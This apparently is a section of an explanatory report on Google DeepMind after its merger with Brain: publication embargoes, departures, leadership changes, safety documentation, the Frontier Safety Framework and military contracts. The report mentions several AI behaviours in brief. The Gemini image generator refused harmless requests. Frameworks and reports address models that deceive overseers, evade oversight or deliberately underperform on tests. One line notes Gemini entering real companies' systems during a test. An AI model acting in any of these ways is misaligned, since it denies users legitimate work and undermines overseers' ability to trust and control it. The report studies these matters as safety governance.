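Some of the blocked or delayed work was commercially awkward for Google as well as useful to rivals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported that the lab had held back research in which Google's models did worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, one former employee said that being unable to publish was a "career killer". All these accounts are based on the same Financial Times article, and nobody outside the lab has counted the papers the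 lab blocked.

From Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4 Argon, the main releases came 5.6 months apart on average, so Google would typically have shipped another model by the end of a six-month embargo. The Chinchilla paper is an example of the research outsiders stood to lose. Meta used its result in the LLaMA models within a year of publication, and a lab with the 2025 rules might well have called the paper strategic.

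In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of a Norwegian AI start-up, doubted that the lab would now release something as important as AlphaFold so readily. The reported embargo does not fully support her doubt, because it covered strategic work on generative AI, and AlphaFold gives little help to someone building a rival to Gemini.

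DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. Dean had already given a fuller defence in his interview with Patel, two months before the Financial Times report. He said Google might never publish a technique it considered critical, might put another into a product first and describe it later, perhaps without every detail, and would publish many others openly. His example was low-light photography on Pixel phones, which Google released in the phone before publishing a proper research paper on the method.

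Dean's argument is reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but much less convincing for papers that showed Google's models performing badly. Such a paper may contain no technique for a rival to copy, and there is no reason to hold it until a product is released. If the scientists' account is right, the lab was also protecting its reputation, which Dean's argument does not address.

### Who left and where they went

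The best figures on departures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. Nolan (2026) reported its findings in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to follow 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and non-technical staff. Because it relied on public information, it may have missed some people.

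In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about 2 to 1. In 2025, it was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of these companies' hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

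By these numbers, the lab had lost its dominance but was still growing. Its research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year, enough to double in three years. The starting point, the second quarter of 2023, may also exaggerate the fall. Brain's researchers joined the new unit in the merger that quarter, and if Zeki counted any of them as new hires, the ratio of twelve to one was too high.

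The lab probably ended the year with more specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, although Nolan calls Zeki's finding a net loss in these areas. Zeki found that these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. Two people joined for every one who left, so for every 100 departures the lab would have lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31.

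Headcount is a poor measure of what the lab lost, though. In June 2026, within a day of each other, Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, who had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers followed Jumper, and by Zeki's count 13 of the AlphaFold paper's 29 authors have now gone. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In December 2025 Dean had told Hemmadi (2025), a reporter for The Logic, that researchers moving between companies were not slowing Google's progress. That was a fair claim a few weeks after Gemini 3, but it would have been harder to defend the following summer.

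### Did the publication rules drive them out?

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that the lab's hiring and retention worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The timing supports this link only loosely, because scientists were describing the stricter rules by April 2025, but the most damaging series of departures began fourteen months later, in June 2026, when staff were frustrated that the lab was falling behind its rivals.

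The leavers' destinations fit the publishing explanation less well. Someone who left mainly to publish would look for a university or an unusually open company, but 39% of the leavers went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which also keep the methods behind their best models secret. The high losses among language-model specialists could be due to either publication limits or pay, because an embargo would cover their papers and rivals pay the most to hire them.

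Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, chiefly large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the race, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they joined the stock market. The shares explain much of this, because an employee who joins before a listing can make a fortune if the price rises, and Alphabet, listed for decades, cannot offer the same chance. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) had presented Google DeepMind's lack of its own listing as an advantage because Hassabis did not have to raise money, but it also made staff harder to keep. Becoming a global interest company, the form of independence DeepMind once wanted, would not have solved this, since such a company would have had no shares to give staff.

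Shares don't explain why 21% went to Meta, which is also a listed company, but Meta was making aggressive cash offers. Google responded with retention bonuses and extra equity for some people. Burnout explains why people wanted to leave better than it explains where they went. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the lab always had to catch up, and moving to another frontier lab seems unlikely to fix that. Some employees also resigned over Google's military contracts.

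The publication rules were probably a secondary cause for most people who left. They may have mattered more to long-serving scientists and to those who founded their own companies, where they could choose what to research and publish. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". That complaint includes the publication rules but is much broader, so changing them alone would not have answered it. A better test of the rules' effect on departures would compare people whose papers the lab held back with similar colleagues whose papers it released, but nobody has published one.

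### Kavukcuoglu's rise and the changes of August 2026

In June 2025, Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu a second job as Google's chief AI architect, a new post in charge of bringing AI into products. Kavukcuoglu had chaired the merged lab's scientific board since 2023 and become its chief technology officer. The appointment also made him a senior vice president who reported directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*. Hassabis, whose deputy he was at the lab, also reported to Pichai.

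On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of the lab. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president of Google DeepMind, in charge of Gemini, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. Nobody received the title of chief executive. In their published messages, Pichai and Hassabis described the chair's role in the lab's work as advisory and did not mention a board for him to chair.

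The change had been under way for some time. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while", and a source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases. Some employees had found Hassabis distant. One engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area, whereas Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was "incredibly hands-on". Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visited California.

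Dean's departure became public the same afternoon. After 27 years at Google, he left with his long-time collaborator Sanjay Ghemawat to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose). It will work on speeding up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering, and Google is an investor. Vinyals and another senior researcher, Quoc Le, went with them. Google told Axios that Hassabis's and Dean's moves were unconnected. Shazeer had already joined OpenAI, so all three of Gemini's co-leads had left within about two months.

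Many staff in London took the reorganisation as a transfer of power to California. Three engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) also concluded that power had moved to California. Google denied this, and a spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

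The staff have the stronger argument about who makes the decisions. Kavukcuoglu, who is in charge of Gemini, frontier research and the app, now works at Google's headquarters and reports to Pichai, and a promise to keep offices and senior people in London does not change that. But he came from within the lab. He had been at DeepMind for thirteen years and started its deep-learning team, while Dean, the best-known leader from Brain, was gone. Whether research keeps its autonomy will depend largely on how many chips Kavukcuoglu gives to projects that don't contribute to Gemini, and Google does not publish those figures.

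The August arrangement appears to have held. On 18 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu signed *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Google's announcement of its newest large model. He and Hassabis had announced Gemini 3 together exactly a year earlier.

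## Safety reviews, safety reports and military work after the merger

Critics claim that the merger made DeepMind less cautious by putting it under Google's product deadlines. Others claim that it gave DeepMind's safety researchers influence over models that hundreds of millions of people use. Both could be true, because a lab can hire more safety researchers and still give them less time. Judging the first claim requires knowing how careful the two companies were before April 2023, and whether rivals that never merged also became less careful.

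DeepMind had been cautious with chatbots. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow 23 rules. People who tried to trick Sparrow got it to break a rule 8% of the time. DeepMind did not release Sparrow, but it had little to lose by holding a chatbot back, because it had no consumer products to defend.

### The Bard review

Google had products to defend, and it began to hurry before the merger. In January 2023, during the code red over ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that Google planned a "green lane" to shorten its fairness and ethics reviews. In April the paper reported that two reviewers had recommended against releasing Bard, Google's chatbot, because it could produce false and dangerous statements. They said Jen Gennai, who led the review group, removed the recommendation from their risk assessment and played down the dangers.

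Gennai denied this. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document, and that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment like Bard went ahead. Bloomberg published similar complaints on 19 April, the day before Google announced the merger. Employees who tested Bard said its advice on landing a plane would have led to a crash and its advice on scuba diving could have killed someone. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

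Google has not published either version of the risk assessment, so outsiders cannot tell who described it correctly. But even by Gennai's account, the reviewers had no power to stop the launch.

All this happened in a part of Google that DeepMind did not run, so the merger cannot have started the rush. It could still have put DeepMind's researchers under the same pressure, because they now had to supply Google's products. They would have faced some of that pressure anyway, since DeepMind was already working on its own competitor to ChatGPT in February 2023.

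### The image generator

In February 2024, Google let users of the Gemini app create pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures that showed German soldiers from 1943 as Black or Asian. The app also refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people. Reviewers had reportedly asked Google to launch the generator without pictures of people. On 22 February, Google stopped the app from generating any pictures of people.

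Prabhakar Raghavan, whose division ran the app, gave two reasons for the failure. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Pichai told staff the results were "completely unacceptable". Hassabis expected the feature to return within weeks, but it took six months and then returned only for some paying users.

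A short list of historical test questions would probably have exposed the problem, so a rushed launch is a plausible explanation. But the safeguard was also badly designed, and more caution of the same kind would have made the problem worse. The app team was still outside Google DeepMind at the time. If anything, the episode suggests that it did not work closely enough with the people who built the model.

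### The missing documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model and said it led common benchmarks. The company did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out two weeks later that Google had promised such reports at a White House meeting in July 2023 and again at an international summit.

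Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. One AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google said in the card that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models became generally available. The full report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, twelve weeks after the model's first public release.

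In late August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, published the letter. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the signatories said Google had broken the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Companies had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government safety institutes had taken part in testing. The lawmakers objected to the delay, the lack of detail about outside tests and Google's refusal to confirm whether Britain's AI Security Institute had been involved.

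Google DeepMind answered that it was keeping its public commitments, including the ones from Seoul. It also said that the British institute and other outside testers checked its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This partly answered the question about the institute, but Google did not say when the tests took place or name the other testers.

Whether Google published the full report late depends on when a model counts as released. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication. Google considered the model a preview until June, and by that definition the report arrived on time. But anyone could use the preview, and calling it one would not have made a dangerous ability any safer. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed schedule. Google's reading of the commitments was defensible,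 but it defeated much of their purpose, because people learned about the risks only after using the model for weeks.

This is the best example of what the merger's critics feared, a powerful model released to the public before its safety documents. But Nolan also reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail, and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither company had merged its labs, and the three cases came within a few weeks of one another, which suggests that competition was the main cause.

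Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. It had published the model card by the day of release, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared the same month. One critic on the newsletter of AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Google had still not named the outside testers, so nobody could ask them to confirm its account.

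### The safety team and the danger thresholds

DeepMind had researchers working on AGI safety long before the merger. In February 2024, the same week the image generator failed, the merged lab announced a larger safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, a robotics professor at Berkeley. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. That August, the lab's AGI safety team said it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team had therefore nearly doubled in under two years.

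The team also helped to write the Frontier Safety Framework, the lab's rules for models that could cause severe harm. The framework is based on critical capability levels, which the lab sets by working out how a model could contribute to a disaster and identifying the minimum abilities it would need. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The cyber level applies the same test to high-impact cyberattacks.

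The lab runs early-warning tests and sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that a model does not cross the level unnoticed between assessments. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the lab must add safeguards and write a safety case before releasing the model outside the company. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

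Google DeepMind has published four versions of these rules:

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | The first critical levels |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | An approach to models that deceive their overseers |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A critical level for harmful manipulation, and safety cases for some large internal uses |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels and stronger protection against theft of a model |

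In 2025, version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework extended safety cases to large internal uses of the most advanced models that could speed up AI research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that such a model could be dangerous even inside the lab, because the company would probably use it to build other models.

The two tracked levels of April 2026 cover harm that is significant but not severe. One applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other applies to models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the lab cannot rule out their undermining human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomed these earlier warnings but criticised the definitions as vague. The tracked weapons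 level differs from the level for severe harm only in using the word "significant" instead of "severe", and Google has not explained how it distinguishes the two.

The lab's way of deciding that a risk is acceptable has a larger weakness. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the lab to consider the models that other companies already offer. Suppose a new Gemini model could help attackers break into power stations, but a rival's public model could do so equally well and had weaker safeguards. Releasing Gemini would add little danger, because attackers could already use the rival's model. This reasoning is sensible for one company considering one release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The lab acknowledges part of this problem, saying that some protections are worth much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

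The governance section of the rules is a single paragraph about clearly defined responsibilities and escalation procedures, and it does not identify anyone who can block a release. The governance centre noted in its assessment that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". The change may only tidy the legal wording, but it is consistent with the lab's direction since 2023.

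### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public at first, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Selected cyber defenders got access through the Fairwind Program, according to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). The program was meant to let them find and repair weaknesses before attackers could use the same model to find them. Google said Argon had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world.

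Wide release followed on 13 October, the day Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and updated the model card. The longer safety report is also dated October, so it came after the first outside users had the model. The lab's rules allow this order. For low-risk releases, such as to a small number of trusted testers, the lab may skip the full assessment if the responsible internal body accepts the risk. A release without the usual guardrails seems a poor fit for that exception, though vetting the users removes much of the danger.

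Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, while the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card was six. For biological and related weapons, Google assesses the model against both the critical level and the lower tracked level. For cyberattacks, it uses only the critical level, because the framework has no tracked level for them. In both areas, the report covers independent outside testing and tests of whether users can get around the safeguards. In the biological section, Google also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly, which would make a low score meaningless. Google concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that the model has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

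Argon's staged release is the best support for the claim that safety researchers gained influence. Dragan, who leads the lab's safety research, co-wrote Google's public account of the safeguards for its flagship product, and the public waited two weeks for the model. But restricted releases were becoming normal by then. Anthropic had limited access to its model Mythos earlier in the year because of its hacking ability. It is also unclear how widely Google applies its new practice. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries up to 5 November, had no separate card for Gemini 4 Carbon, which selected users received in late October, though Google may regard Argon's documents as covering both models.

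In 2026, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during a test. Other developers' models had done the same in their own tests.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, has graded the main AI companies since late 2024. Google DeepMind's overall grade rose from D+ in the first edition to C− in July 2025, and then to C, with 2.08 points out of 4.3, in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

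Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Google DeepMind again received a C, with 2.01 points. It came third, behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28), while Meta scored 1.32.

| Area | Google DeepMind's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information sharing | B− |
| Risk assessment | C+ |
| Current harms | C |
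| Safety frameworks | C |
| Governance and accountability | C− |
| Existential safety | D |

No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety, meaning its preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The small fall in Google DeepMind's overall score is hard to interpret, partly because the institute had added two indicators, one of them on military use. The panel also saw no evidence from after 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the Argon report.

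The experts praised the lab's expanded framework and its watermarks for AI-generated material. They wanted an executive risk officer and independent audits. They could not tell which internal body could halt a release without top executives' approval. It had been similarly unclear whether reviewers could stop the launch of Bard in 2023.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the panel's finding that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI did so without going through a merger, and both still scored higher than Google DeepMind. The index has no grades from before April 2023, so it cannot show whether the merger made the lab more or less careful.

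### The dropped pledge and the Pentagon agreement

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google responded with AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. For DeepMind's staff, the principles were a public, company-wide counterpart to the promise their founders had obtained in 2014.

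Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025, the same day the lab published version 2.0 of its safety framework. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in a post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on technology that supports national security. The revised principles promised human oversight and respect for international law but did not rule out any particular use.

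In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. "Lawful" is a weak limit because the government can change its own rules and interpret them in secret. The contract contained some restrictions, but Nolan reports that Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the lab, publicly dismissed them as "meaningless weasel words". More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter urging Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The agreement was still in place in August 2026.

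Google would probably have signed such an agreement without the merger. It had sold cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion shared with Amazon. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals for classified use. Google could have refused, but that would have been expensive. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

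The merger changed whose work the Pentagon received. If the labs had stayed apart, Google could have sold the military a model built by Brain while DeepMind kept its founders' promise. Once both labs were building Gemini, DeepMind's researchers could no longer keep their work out of a government contract unless Google kept Gemini out of it. They might have kept that control if Google had responded to competition without merging the labs.

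### Resignations and the union bid

Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June 2026 and named the Pentagon deal as the trigger. He wrote that he had argued against the deal inside the company for months and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. His experience suggests that the merger did not give safety researchers influence over who buys the company's models, though they may still be able to improve the models' safeguards.

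In May, a group of DeepMind employees in London began the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Nolan traces the campaign to the deletion of the weapons pledge and says the Pentagon deal finally triggered it. Before either event, in May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts.

Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. By August, the two sides were arguing about which employees the union would represent. A larger group would require the organisers to win over more people, including some who may not care about military work. Google said the process was at an early stage and it would keep negotiating in good faith. Some employees feared the lab's new leadership in California would be less accommodating.

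Even if the union wins recognition, it may not get a say over military contracts. When British authorities order an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree to bargain over who may use Gemini, although an organised workforce could still make it harder for the company to refuse.
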